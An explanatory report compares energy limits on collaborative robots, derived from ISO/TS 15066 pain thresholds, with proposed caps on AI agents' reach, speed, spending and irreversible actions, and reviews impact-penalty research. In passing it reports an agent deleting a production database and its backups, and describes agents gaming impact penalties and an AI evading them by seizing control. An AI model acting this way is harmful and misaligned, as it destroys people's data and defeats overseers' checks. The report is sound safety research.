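# Kinetic-energy limits on robots as a model for limiting the impact of AI agents

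## The question: can software agents have something like a speed limit?

Limiting a robot's kinetic energy is one way to make it safe for people to work beside it. Kinetic energy is half a body's mass times the square of its speed. A robot arm with four kilograms of moving mass, travelling at a quarter of a metre per second, carries an eighth of a joule, about as much as a small apple gains in a fall of thirteen centimetres. A blunt arm that light and slow cannot break a rib by striking it, whatever program it runs and even if its camera has missed the person. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, likewise note that low inertia and yielding materials reduce the severity of an impact even when collision avoidance fails. They add that clamping and sharp tools need separate criteria.

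AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a task by acting through other software, have no obvious counterpart to this limit. An agent that holds one credential (a password or key that a system accepts as proof of permission) can delete a company's data with a single command. An engineer's blog post, *Agent Blast Radius* (tianpan.co, 2026), describes a coding agent that erased a production database and its backups in nine seconds. The size of the command gave no indication of how much data would be lost.

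It is an open question whether caps on what a software agent can access, how fast it acts, how much it can spend and what it can irreversibly destroy could limit the harm it does, as an energy cap limits the harm a robot arm can do. The comparison raises this question but is not an established doctrine.

### Injury as a transfer of energy

The robot limit is based on an idea from injury research. In 1961 the experimental psychologist James Gibson identified the agents of injury as mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical and electrical energy passing into the body. *Injuries are not accidents* (Bonilla-Escobar and Gutiérrez, 2014) credits him as the first to define these agents clearly. Before then, people had long treated injuries as accidents that nobody could foresee.

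William Haddon, a physician who headed the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, turned this into a method of prevention. His *Energy damage and the Ten Countermeasures Strategies* (1973) describes events in which energy moves in such amounts, and so fast, that it damages living bodies or objects, and sets out ten ways to reduce the losses. *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (Runyan and Baker, 2009) explains the parallel with infectious disease: energy causes a fracture roughly as a microbe causes a fever. One of Haddon's strategies is not to gather the energy at all, and another is to keep energy and people apart, as a sidewalk does. A third is to reduce the amount of energy, for which *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* gives the example of a lower top speed for cars.

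With this approach, a designer needs to know how much energy the machine can deliver and how much the body can bear, but does not have to predict what will cause an accident. A crash may begin with ice, a burst tyre or a drunk driver, and a lower speed reduces its energy in every case. Runyan and Baker also stress that most of Haddon's strategies work passively, without asking people to protect themselves. A weak robot arm limits the harm to a worker beside it even if the worker is distracted or the programmer has made a mistake.

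The World Health Organization still defines injury in terms of energy. *Developing a Fundamental Theoretical Definition for Athletic Injury* reproduces its definition, which describes injury as a bodily lesion caused by acute exposure to more energy than the body tolerates. But even in medicine, the energy view has never covered every injury. Drowning and strangulation injure people by depriving them of something vital, and Bonilla-Escobar and Gutiérrez list them as a separate kind of cause.

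### Leveson's objection

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that computers had made the most common accident models too narrow, because those models assume an uncontrolled release of energy. A society that depends on information systems can also be harmed when information is lost or wrong, and the losses may be financial or scientific as well as physical. Leveson proposed treating accidents as failures of control, in which the design, operation or management of a system failed to enforce a safety constraint.

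One of Leveson's examples is a chemical reactor in England. The programmers had instructions to make the computer leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm if any fault occurred. One day, catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and held the flow at its low rate. The reactor overheated and a relief valve discharged the contents into the air, although every component had worked as its designers specified.

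The reactor still fits Haddon's scheme in one respect, because a smaller charge in the vessel would have released less. Inadequate control explains why the accident happened, and energy partly explains how bad it could get. Leveson's objection is much harder to answer where the loss consists of information. The same command can delete a table of ten customers or a table of ten million, and no physical quantity separates the two cases as speed separates a tap from a blow. Leveson calls the wider problem the "curse of flexibility", meaning that software is free of most of the limits that materials and physical laws place on what engineers can build from steel.

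Leveson returned to the subject in a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. She pointed out that software releases bits, not energy, and that nobody can judge its safety apart from the system it controls. Firing a gun is safe in an empty desert but not in a crowded mall, even though the gun and the energy of the bullet are the same. A useful limit on an agent therefore has to take account of what the agent is connected to, not just the agent's own properties.

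The objection also applies to robots. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research organisation for the safety of physical AI, note in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that existing robot safety standards cover only immediate harm from impact. They give the example of a robot handing a knife to a toddler, which it could do slowly and gently, well within any energy limit.

### Agents, tool calls and rewards

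A typical agent today consists of a language model and a program that runs the model in a loop. The model receives a task and writes text, which may include a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call. The program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. A tool call may run a command, edit a file or send a message. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) lists moving money, deploying code, deleting data and disclosing information among the things fleets of agents now do through tool calls.

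Much of the theory about limiting agents uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a way of training systems by trial and error. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total of these numbers, usually giving later ones somewhat less weight. Rewards shape a language-model agent's policy during training, but the agent normally receives none while working in an office.

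Suppose a designer rewards an agent for each gigabyte of disk space it frees. The agent earns reward for deleting temporary files, but also for deleting the only copy of last year's accounts. The loss of the accounts is a side effect, a change that the agent causes although the task did not require it and the designer did not intend it. The reward function had no term for the accounts. The designer could add one, but would then have to think of everything else on the disk that matters. A robot's builder can avoid this sort of prediction by limiting the robot's kinetic energy.

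### Reach, speed, resources and reversibility

Four quantities are candidates for the role that energy plays in a robot.

Reach is the set of systems, data and people that an agent's actions can affect. An assistant that can open one employee's mailbox has a much smaller reach than one with administrator access to every mailbox in the company. Engineers call the worst case the blast radius. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) measures it in records, accounts, systems or dollars.

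An agent's speed is the number of actions it can take in a given time. If a customer-service agent can send only ten emails an hour, its supervisor has time to notice a wrong price in the first few. Without that limit, the agent might email every customer before anyone reads one of the messages. The comparison with robots is weaker than it sounds, because slowing a robot arm softens its impact, but delaying a deletion command doesn't reduce the damage it does.

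Resources are the money, computing time and storage an agent can use up. Giving a shopping agent a prepaid card with fifty dollars on it, instead of access to the company's main account, limits how much money it can lose.

Reversibility concerns whether anyone can undo an action's effects, and how much effort or money that would take. A user can restore a file from the trash folder with a click, but can recover a file the agent has overwritten only if somebody kept a copy. Nobody can take back an email once it has reached a stranger.

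No law combines these four quantities the way physics combines mass and speed into kinetic energy, though there are proposals for combining some of them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* adapts a formula that banks use for bad loans and writes expected harm as, roughly, the probability of a harmful action times its severity times the blast radius. Severity depends on recoverability, which corresponds to the share of a loan that the bank gets back after a default. The probability grows with the number of steps between reviews. If each step has a chance h of doing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. When h is one in a thousand, that chance is about 10 per cent over a hundred steps and about 63 per cent over a thousand.

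*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* acknowledges that h is hard to estimate, because harmful actions are rare and attackers work to make past rates misleading. The robot limit needs no such estimate. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be to set the probability of a harmful action to one and ask how much harm its severity and blast radius still allow. That calculation can't treat recoverability as fixed, because an attacker may be able to reduce it, for instance by destroying the backups first.

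### A price on impact and a hard cap

Impact measures are formulas that assign a number to how much an action changes the world. Designers can use them in two ways. They can subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for each unit of impact it causes, or they can impose a hard cap, which something outside the agent enforces regardless of what the agent stands to gain. If the penalty is one point per unit, an agent that can earn a hundred points by causing sixty units of impact still gains forty points by doing so. A hard cap of ten units would block the action. Most theoretical work on impact measures has aimed at penalties.

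*Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (Held, McCarthy and colleagues, 2017) combines a penalty with a hard limit. It studies a robot arm that learns a task in simulation and then has to adapt to the real world, where its first attempts may be bad. The researchers gave the arm a safety rule, such as a minimum distance from people, and subtracted from its reward a penalty that grew with the square of any violation. Such a penalty guarantees compliance only once training has converged, and an arm can break things long before then. So they also clamped the torque, the turning force of the motors. If the policy outputs a torque of 50 and the limit is 10, the motor receives 10. The clamp works from the first movement, however little the policy has learned.

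A cap also limits useful work. An arm with weak motors takes longer over each task, and a cap low enough to prevent all harm may leave the agent unable to do its job.

### Who has made the comparison

No established theory equates an energy limit on a robot with a limit on a software agent. The torque work by Held and colleagues comes closest from the side of robotics, because it ties the size of the limit to how far the policy has earned trust. Their reasoning starts from a bound: expected damage is at most the probability that the arm breaks its safety rule, times the most damage it could then do. They assume that this maximum rises in proportion to the torque limit. With suitable units, the requirement becomes

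probability of a violation × torque limit ≤ tolerable damage.

If the tolerable expected damage is 1, an arm that breaks the rule half the time may use a torque of 2, and an arm that breaks it one time in twenty may use 20. The procedure starts with a torque limit low enough that the expected damage would be tolerable even if the arm were certain to break the rule. After each round of practice, it measures the violation rate, adds a margin for how much the next change of policy or torque might raise that rate, and resets the limit. In the experiments, the arm improved at its tasks while its expected damage stayed within the tolerable level.

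Held and colleagues say their method would work with any limit that controls how much damage an unsafe policy can do, such as a limit on velocity, but they do not extend it to software. They also assume the link between torque and damage rather than measuring it, and they bound only the average damage, so a rare severe impact is still possible. Other roboticists have studied how physical limits relate to harm. For example, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) derives a maximum speed and kinetic energy from the forces at which people feel pain.

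The nearest equivalent in software is what engineers call blast radius. Like Haddon, they ask how bad an event could be before asking what might cause it. tianpan.co treats the nine-second deletion as a permissions problem, since the agent had a right to delete that none of its legitimate tasks required. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes nested layers of containment. The innermost is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts what the agent can read, change or contact. The next layers are restrictions on files and network access, then rate limits (caps on how many requests may pass in a given time), and finally a spending cap. These layers correspond fairly well to reach, speed and resources, but they leave out reversibility. *The Irreversibility Budget* proposes to manage reversibility as an operating system manages memory. A program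 beneath the agents keeps a running total of the loss that would probably remain after recovery from each action, and it refuses any action that would push the total over the budget or refers it to a higher authority. The total has to cover the whole fleet, because fifty purchasing agents, each within its own cap, may all react to the same price spike and together spend far more than the company meant to risk.

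*Bounded Agents* (2026) goes furthest towards a formal limit. It gives every resource a blast-radius score between 0 and 1 and every agent a ceiling, and each action uses up part of the ceiling. An agent with a ceiling of 0.6 that has already used 0.4 can still touch a resource with a score of 0.1, but not one with a score of 0.3. The paper proves that when an agent delegates work to another agent, the second can never reach more than the first, so an attacker who takes over a sub-agent can use only what remains of that sub-agent's ceiling. The proof takes the scores as given. The people who deploy the system derive them from the company's own risk documents, and if they score a production database at 0.1 because they overlooked that its backups sit on the same disk, the company can lose both even when the agent stays within its ceiling.

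## How a robot's speed limit is derived from measurements of pain

Engineers can calculate a robot's speed limit from experiments in which volunteers reported when pressure on their skin began to hurt, whereas the people who deploy a software agent have to choose its blast-radius scores by judgment. The method appears in *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that engineers usually call ISO/TS 15066. It describes four ways for people and industrial robots to share a workspace. One of them, power and force limiting, allows a moving robot to touch a person as long as the force and energy of the contact stay under set thresholds.

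### From a tolerable force to a top speed

The calculation treats a collision as two blocks with a spring between them. One block represents the robot, with mass m_R and speed v. The other represents the body part, with mass m_H, and is at rest. The spring represents skin and muscle, and its stiffness k is the force needed to compress it by one unit of distance. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* sets out the steps in full.

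When the robot arrives, the spring shortens. It slows the robot and pushes the body part forward until both move at the same speed. At that moment the spring is at its shortest and the force on the tissue is at its greatest. Total momentum (mass times speed) stays the same throughout, so the shared speed is

v* = m_R v / (m_R + m_H).

The two blocks moving together have less kinetic energy than the robot had on its own. Subtracting ½(m_R + m_H)v*² from ½m_R v² leaves

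½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).

Engineers call μ the reduced mass. It is always smaller than either of the two masses. The missing energy is now in the spring, and a spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds F²/2k. If F is the largest force the body part can tolerate, the robot must therefore keep ½μv² at or below F²/2k, which gives a top speed of

v = F / √(μk).

It makes no difference whether the tissue then bounces back or absorbs the energy, because the force has already peaked.

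*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's figures for each region of the body. The forearm has a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre and tolerates a force of 160 newtons, or 320 if the contact is brief. Its effective mass is 2 kilograms, more than the forearm's own weight of about 1.4, because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it.

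Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms hits a forearm that is free to move. The reduced mass is 10 × 2 / 12, or 1.67 kilograms. The tissue can absorb 320² / 80,000 = 1.28 joules, and the robot's speed limit is 320 / √(1.67 × 40,000) = 1.24 metres per second, about walking pace. At that speed the robot carries 7.7 joules. Only a sixth of this goes into the tissue, because the robot pushes the forearm along with it.

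### Heavier robots and trapped limbs

Doubling the robot's mass to 20 kilograms lowers the limit only slightly, to 1.19 metres per second, because a heavy robot knocks a light forearm aside and the force depends mostly on the forearm's inertia. The robot's mass matters more in a collision with the chest, which has an effective mass of 40 kilograms and is harder to push aside.

It matters most when the robot traps a limb against something solid, such as a table. The limb can't recoil, so all of the robot's kinetic energy goes into the tissue and the robot's full mass takes the place of μ. The tolerable force is also lower, because the pressure lasts. The same formula then gives these top speeds:

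| Contact | Tolerable force | 10 kg robot | 20 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forearm, free to recoil | 320 N | 1.24 m/s | 1.19 m/s |
| Chest, free to recoil | 280 N | 0.63 m/s | 0.48 m/s |
| Forearm, trapped | 160 N | 0.25 m/s | 0.18 m/s |

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* points out that the specification lowers the tolerable force for a trapped limb but leaves the reduced mass unchanged, as though the arm could still recoil. This gives the 10-kilogram robot a speed limit of 0.62 metres per second. According to the two-block model, a trapped forearm hit at that speed would experience a peak force of about 390 newtons, which exceeds even the threshold for brief contact.

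*ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (Kirschner et al., 2022) compares several readings of the specification. For contact between a Franka Emika arm and a hand, the formula with the reduced mass allowed 1.29 metres per second, but the forces measured at that speed exceeded 500 newtons, above the threshold of 280. With the robot's own effective mass in place of the reduced mass, the limit fell to 0.40 metres per second, and the measured forces were 289 and 228 newtons.

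The formula can also be too strict. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) found that a robot arm could move safely at 0.45 metres per second when covered with a soft skin that triggered the emergency stop on contact. The specification would limit the arm to 0.13 metres per second wherever it might trap someone.

The specification estimates a robot's effective mass by adding the load to half the mass of its moving parts, so an arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram gripper has an estimated effective mass of 10 kilograms. The true figure changes with the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. It is usually lower than the estimate, which makes the speed limit stricter than necessary, but in some postures it is higher and the calculated speed is unsafe. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi control the motors so that the arm responds to a push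 as a lighter arm would. This reduces its effective mass and allows it to move faster, but only while the controller works.

### Where the pain thresholds come from

The specification sets its thresholds at the onset of pain and allows no injuries, even slight ones. Such a choice assumes that pain begins at a lower pressure than mild injury does, as Park, Han and colleagues (2019) state in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*. If so, a limit based on pain leaves a margin before injury, and researchers can test it on volunteers.

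Many of the figures come from a project at the University of Mainz. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes how the researchers mapped pain thresholds by slowly pressing a small, angular plunger against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. People can tolerate more force in a short blow than under slow pressure, so the specification at least doubles the limits for contacts of less than half a second, except on the face, skull and forehead, where they stay the same.

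The Mainz study supports only some of the thresholds. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022), the study's pressure limits apply when a fairly sharp part of the robot traps the body, while the limits for blunt contacts and impacts are preliminary estimates from earlier literature. These estimates would include the forearm's limit of 160 newtons, on which the example's top speed of 1.24 metres per second depends. The top speed is proportional to the force threshold, so if the true threshold were a fifth lower, the top speed would also be a fifth lower and the permitted energy would fall by 36 per cent.

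To replace the estimates with measurements, Behrens and colleagues recruited 112 volunteers and tested 28 places on the body. They imitated an impact by swinging a weighted pendulum at the volunteer, raising its speed a little each time until the volunteer reported slight pain. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so that they would not tense their muscles before the blow. The team's doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there might damage nerves that control essential functions.

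Men and women had different pain thresholds in some regions of the body, so Behrens and colleagues built a statistical model that calculates a limit for a chosen percentile of a mixed workforce. Someone therefore has to decide what share of people the limit should protect. Han and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, also found that thresholds varied widely across the body, with pain at joints, muscles and nerves beginning anywhere from 53 to 148 newtons per square centimetre. ISO expects the values to change in later editions.

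### Energy limits for drones

Aviation law also limits energy, but at much higher levels. Under the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2019/945, a drone in class C1 must either have a take-off mass under 900 grams or transmit less than 80 joules to a person's head if it hits at terminal velocity, the steady speed it reaches when falling. The two options are not equivalent. A drone just under 900 grams carries about 160 joules at 19 metres per second, the class's top speed in level flight, although only part of that energy would pass into whatever it hit.

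In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation rules limits some drones by the severity of the injury they could cause. A Category 2 drone, which may fly over people, must not injure anyone as badly as a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (about 15 joules) of kinetic energy on impact. The threshold for Category 3 is 25 foot-pounds (about 34 joules), but these drones may not fly over open-air gatherings. Both categories also forbid exposed rotating parts that would cut skin, because an energy limit alone would not prevent cuts.

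For comparison, the ISO limit for blunt contact with the face is 0.11 joules. A factory worker may brush against a robot every day, whereas a falling drone is a rare accident, so regulators can reasonably tolerate more harm from each drone collision. The physics that links speed to energy does not determine how much energy is acceptable.

### How controllers keep to the limit

One way to enforce a limit is to build an arm that cannot exceed it. Vermeulen and Wisse (2010), in *Intrinsically Safe Robot Arm*, designed an arm that cannot cause pain even if its control system fails. They derived two constraints from pain thresholds. The first limits the motors' torque so that the arm can't squeeze too hard, and the second requires a heavier arm to move more slowly so that it can't strike too hard. A spring balances the arm's weight, so the motors can be weak.

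Most robots have stronger motors, so software has to limit them. One method is an energy tank, a running total of the energy the controller may still add to the arm. The tank starts with a fixed number of joules. Before each command takes effect, the software calculates how much energy the command would add and subtracts that amount from the tank. Once the tank is empty, the controller can add no more. If a 10-kilogram arm starts from rest with 1.28 joules in its tank, its controller can't drive it faster than 0.51 metres per second, even if a fault makes the controller command full speed.

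*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) describes a tank designed to meet the specification's energy limit directly. The tank also accounts for energy from outside, for instance when a person shoves the robot's arm. It limits the robot to 0.51 metres per second, well below the 1.24 allowed by the formula for a free limb, because it limits all of the robot's kinetic energy, as if none of it could go into moving the person's arm. Other designs put energy back into the tank when the robot's arm loses some through braking or friction. The controller can then use more energy than the tank held at the start, so the designer has to allow for the refills.

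Choosing the size of the tank is difficult, because a small one may run out of energy before the robot finishes its task, while a large one may never restrain the robot. With 500 joules, the same arm could reach 10 metres per second. A tank that size would still ensure passivity, a mathematical condition which means that the robot cannot generate energy without limit. Engineers often use tanks to meet this condition, but *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* warns that they often confuse passivity with safety, and that an oversized tank may have little use beyond completing a proof.

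How quickly a robot releases energy also matters. An arm that releases ten joules over ten seconds moves gently, but one that releases them in a hundredth of a second jerks before anyone can step back. Some controllers therefore also limit power, the energy delivered per second. Enforcing both limits strictly is hard. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* describes one recent design that can strictly limit either energy or power, but not both at the same time.

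A control barrier function works differently. It is a formula for how far the robot is from the edge of a safe region, and the software uses it to correct commands before they reach the motors. If K is the robot's kinetic energy and K_max the limit, the software can require that

rate of increase of K ≤ α(K_max − K),

where α is a constant that the designer chooses. With α at 2 per second and the limit at 1.28 joules, an arm that carries 0.28 joules may gain energy at up to 2 joules per second. At 1.18 joules it may gain only 0.2 per second, and at the limit it may gain none. If a command would break the rule, the software substitutes the closest command that complies. It does not need to know what task the command was meant to serve.

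*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the limit to the situation. It uses a program, called a shield, that sits between the robot and whatever chooses its movements. In every control cycle, the shield takes the next intended movement and adds a braking manoeuvre to the end. It then calculates everywhere the robot and the person could be during that time, assuming no part of the person moves faster than 1.6 metres per second. If they might touch, it checks whether the robot could trap the person and whether the robot's energy would be low enough for that kind of contact. If the check fails, the robot carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

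The shield was tested in simulation, using recorded movements of people stacking blocks or driving screws beside a robot. A shielded robot with a blunt tool completed 93 per cent of the movement it would have made without any protection. A fixed cap of 0.25 metres per second allowed 39 per cent, and a system that always stopped before contact allowed 59 per cent. In separate collision tests with a real robot, no measured force or energy exceeded its limit. The guarantee depends on a motion-tracking system that reports the person's position within a known margin of error.

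Held and colleagues instead adjust the limit to the policy, giving a less trusted policy a lower torque limit. They trained a PR2 robot in simulation to swirl a cup without tipping it, then moved it to a second simulation in which its parts were much lighter. The torque limit started at 0.1 newton-metres and could rise to 3, but it could fall again if the robot broke its safety rule more often. When the researchers left out the margin for changes in either the policy or the torque limit, the expected damage exceeded the tolerable level.

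The researchers also tried the method on a real PR2 with a cup full of almonds. In a little over eight minutes of swirling, the robot spilled an average of 7.8 almonds, compared with 18.2 without the torque limits. The method is supposed to start with a torque limit low enough that even a policy that always breaks the rule would be acceptable. But the real arm had so much friction that the limit had to start at 1.8 newton-metres to get it moving, while the tolerable damage was set at 1.3. At 1.8, the bound held only if the robot broke the rule less than about 72 per cent of the time. The experiment still stayed within its damage limit.

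### Where the limit fails

A needle and a foam ball can strike with the same energy, but the needle causes sharp pain because it concentrates the energy on a point, while the ball spreads it out and may cause no pain. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* puts the needle's pressure above 1,000 newtons per square centimetre and the ball's below 50. The specification therefore limits pressure as well as force. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), the German insurers' guidance for people who build and install these systems, treats an installation as unacceptable if it exceeds either limit. Padding alone is not enough, because a soft but forceful push can still overload deeper tissue or knock someone over.

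The energy limit is much lower for sharp tools. Thumm and colleagues list 1.3 joules as the permitted energy for a blunt contact with the forearm, which matches the 1.28 in the example, but only 0.02 joules, 65 times less, if a sharp edge traps the forearm. To meet the lower limit, a 10-kilogram arm would have to slow from half a metre per second to about six centimetres per second. Picking up a knife barely changes the arm's mass and need not change its speed, so a controller that monitors only kinetic energy would not detect the added danger. A fixed speed limit does not solve this either. Thumm and colleagues note that at 0.25 metres per second, even a light robot can injure someone with a sharp tool, and a heavy one can exceed the force limits with a blunt tool.

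The limit also depends on which part of the body the robot hits. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, calculated a top speed of 0.50 metres per second for a KUKA arm hitting a person's chest. They ran the arm at 0.42 metres per second when a person was near. They read the specification as forbidding any contact with the head, so they made the arm stop whenever the person's head came within 60 centimetres. This required a camera and software that could recognise a head.

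A robot without such sensors has to move slowly enough to be safe in the worst case. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* calculates that a Franka arm that might hit any part of the body, and might trap it, would be limited to about 0.10 metres per second. If sensors showed that the arm could hit only a forearm that was free to recoil, it could average 1.7 metres per second. Working at a useful speed therefore requires some reliance on perception, which a simple energy cap avoids.

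Some harm doesn't depend on the energy of a contact. A robot on a car assembly line might leave a brake bolt loose while moving slowly, and the car might crash a month later. No limit on the arm's speed would prevent this. ISO also lists hazards such as fumes, hot materials and parts that fly out of the machine, which it leaves to a separate risk assessment for each use. The speed limit also doesn't account for repeated or prolonged contact. A worker who guides a robot by hand all day may strain a joint even if no single push is painful.

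These problems have changed what engineers may call safe. When ISO revised ISO 10218-2, its main standard for robot installations, in 2025, it kept the contact limits from the 2016 specification but dropped the idea of a collaborative robot. Now only an application, meaning a particular robot with its tool, workpiece and surroundings, can count as collaborative. An arm that passes with a foam gripper may fail with a blade. Leveson makes the same point about software with the example of the gun in the desert and in the mall.

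### Five properties of the robot limit

Within the range where it applies, the robot limit works because of five properties, though it meets some of them only in part. No standard lists them together. This report uses them to assess proposed limits on software agents.

1. Anyone can measure the quantity without knowing the agent's goal. An inspector can weigh an arm's parts and time its movements without reading its program or asking what it is making.

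2. The quantity bounds the worst harm. If a blunt robot can put no more than 1.28 joules into a forearm, the force of the blow cannot exceed 320 newtons in the two-block model, whatever caused the collision. The bound covers injury by contact. It needs a different figure for sharp edges, and it does not apply to the loose brake bolt.

3. The quantity adds up across steps and copies. An energy tank can deduct one movement after another from the same account, and two arms that carry half a joule each can deliver at most one joule between them. Pain does not add up so neatly. The thresholds apply to single contacts, and ISO asks designers to consider repeated ones without giving a formula for them.

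4. Something outside the controller enforces the limit. The DGUV guidance does not count a speed or force limit that exists only in the robot's ordinary program. Inspectors must switch it off before they measure a collision, or assume the highest speed and force the robot can produce. ISO requires a password or similar protection on the safety settings, and a way to tell whether anyone has changed them. An energy tank meets this condition only if the controller cannot refill it at will.

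5. The threshold comes from measured harm. Researchers pressed and struck volunteers until it hurt, and engineers worked back from the results to a speed. Some of the current figures are still estimates, but anyone who doubts the 320 newtons for a brief blow to the forearm can test it with a pendulum and a group of volunteers.

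## Theory: attempts to define a quantity of impact

A cap on a software agent's impact would need a number for how much an action changes the world, as joules measure a robot's energy. Yudkowsky's *Safe impact measure* (2015), an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, set two requirements for such a number. It must reflect every change to anything people might care about, and it must not be so sensitive that every plan looks dangerous.

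Nobody can list everything people care about. Yudkowsky hoped that a designer could instead measure an AI's total effect on the world, which would be at least as large as its effect on the things people care about. Kinetic energy provides an upper limit of this kind for a blunt robot arm.

### Why physical change is the wrong quantity

Counting the particles an action moves is a simple way to measure impact, but it fails to distinguish between actions because everything with mass pulls on everything else. In Arbital's example, a one-gram weight on Earth accelerates the Moon towards it by about 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, and a sneeze has a minute effect on atoms in distant galaxies. A penalty for each particle affected would reduce every plan's reward by the same huge amount, so it would not change which plan the agent chose.

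Measuring impact by adding up how far particles move fails for a similar reason. Weather is chaotic, so a sneeze today may rearrange the air over a whole continent a year from now, and almost any plan would get an enormous score. Arbital's *Low impact* points out that an agent might then see little extra penalty for causing a hurricane on purpose, since the air was going to move anyway. The flaw might not show up during training, because an agent with a crude model of the world would predict few effects from most of its actions. It would seem to avoid impact until its model improved and every action appeared to affect everything.

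The amount of matter moved is also a poor guide to harm. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The penalty is the same for a kilogram of oxygen as for a kilogram of poison. If the reaction that produces poison creates slightly less waste for the same output, the system will choose it. Raising the penalty strengthens that preference, until the penalty is so high that the plant stops running.

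### Comparing the world with and without the agent

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed to measure coarse features of the world instead of particles. They give the AI a total utility of

U = u − μR,

where u is its success at a task such as filtering spam, R is its impact and μ is a weight. They put an upper bound on u but none on R, so that the AI cannot justify an enormous impact with an enormous success.

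To calculate R, the AI makes two predictions of the future. In one it has been switched on, an event they call X. In the other, ¬X, it never started. To make ¬X a real possibility, they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The designers also choose millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V stands for one combination of values for all of them, a possible measure is

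R = the largest value of |P(V given X) − P(V given ¬X)| over all combinations V.

Suppose one combination has a probability of 3 per cent if the AI stays off and 5 per cent if it runs, and no other combination shifts by more. R is then 0.02. Slight shifts in the positions of atoms do not count unless they make some combination more or less likely. The AI only needs to estimate the variables, so nobody has to measure them. The designers must leave out anything tied too closely to the AI itself, such as its electricity use, although they could include the electricity use of the surrounding county.

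Using probabilities also keeps some chaotic effects from making R large. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and goes on to swing a very close election to Alice. The breakfast has a large effect, but nobody could have predicted which candidate it would help. Alice's chance of winning is almost the same in both predictions, so R stays small.

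The variables are numerous and varied because an AI should then find it hard to gain great power without disturbing some of them. An AI that already controlled the world could hold every variable at its usual value, so the penalty has to deter the AI before it gains that control. Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest replacing the physical variables with a large set of utility functions, and measuring how much learning that the AI is running would change the expected value of any of them. The measures that researchers have since tested are likewise based more on goals and options than on physical quantities.

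### A baseline, a deviation and a weight

Lindner and colleagues show that most proposals have the same form:

reward for the task − λ × d(actual state, baseline state).

A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. The baseline is the state the designer compares it with, d measures how far apart the two states are, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The designer can choose the baseline, d and λ separately.

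Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why they penalize impact instead of forbidding it. A ban on irreversible changes would make an agent walk around a vase in its path, but it would also prevent the agent from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. With a suitable penalty weight λ, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the few seconds the agent would save by walking through it, but the penalty for breaking the eggs does not outweigh the reward for making the omelette.

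A penalty on impact can sometimes have the same effect as a cap. Lindner and colleagues note that λ, the penalty per unit of impact, can serve as a Lagrange multiplier, set so that an agent that maximises its reward stays within a given limit. But the λ required depends on how much the agent stands to gain. To deter it from causing 60 units of impact, λ has to be above 1.7 points per unit if the agent would gain 100 points, and above 16.7 if it would gain 1,000.

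Designers often start with a high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does useful work. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of good values can be narrow, and that lowering λ by a single step may take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm.

### What to compare the world with

The easiest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. With this baseline, the agent can be penalized for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues describe a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent is penalized. It can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt before the customer gets it.

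An inaction baseline compares the current world with the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Armstrong and Levinstein's switched-off world is a similar baseline, although an AI that is switched on can affect people just by being present, even if it does nothing.

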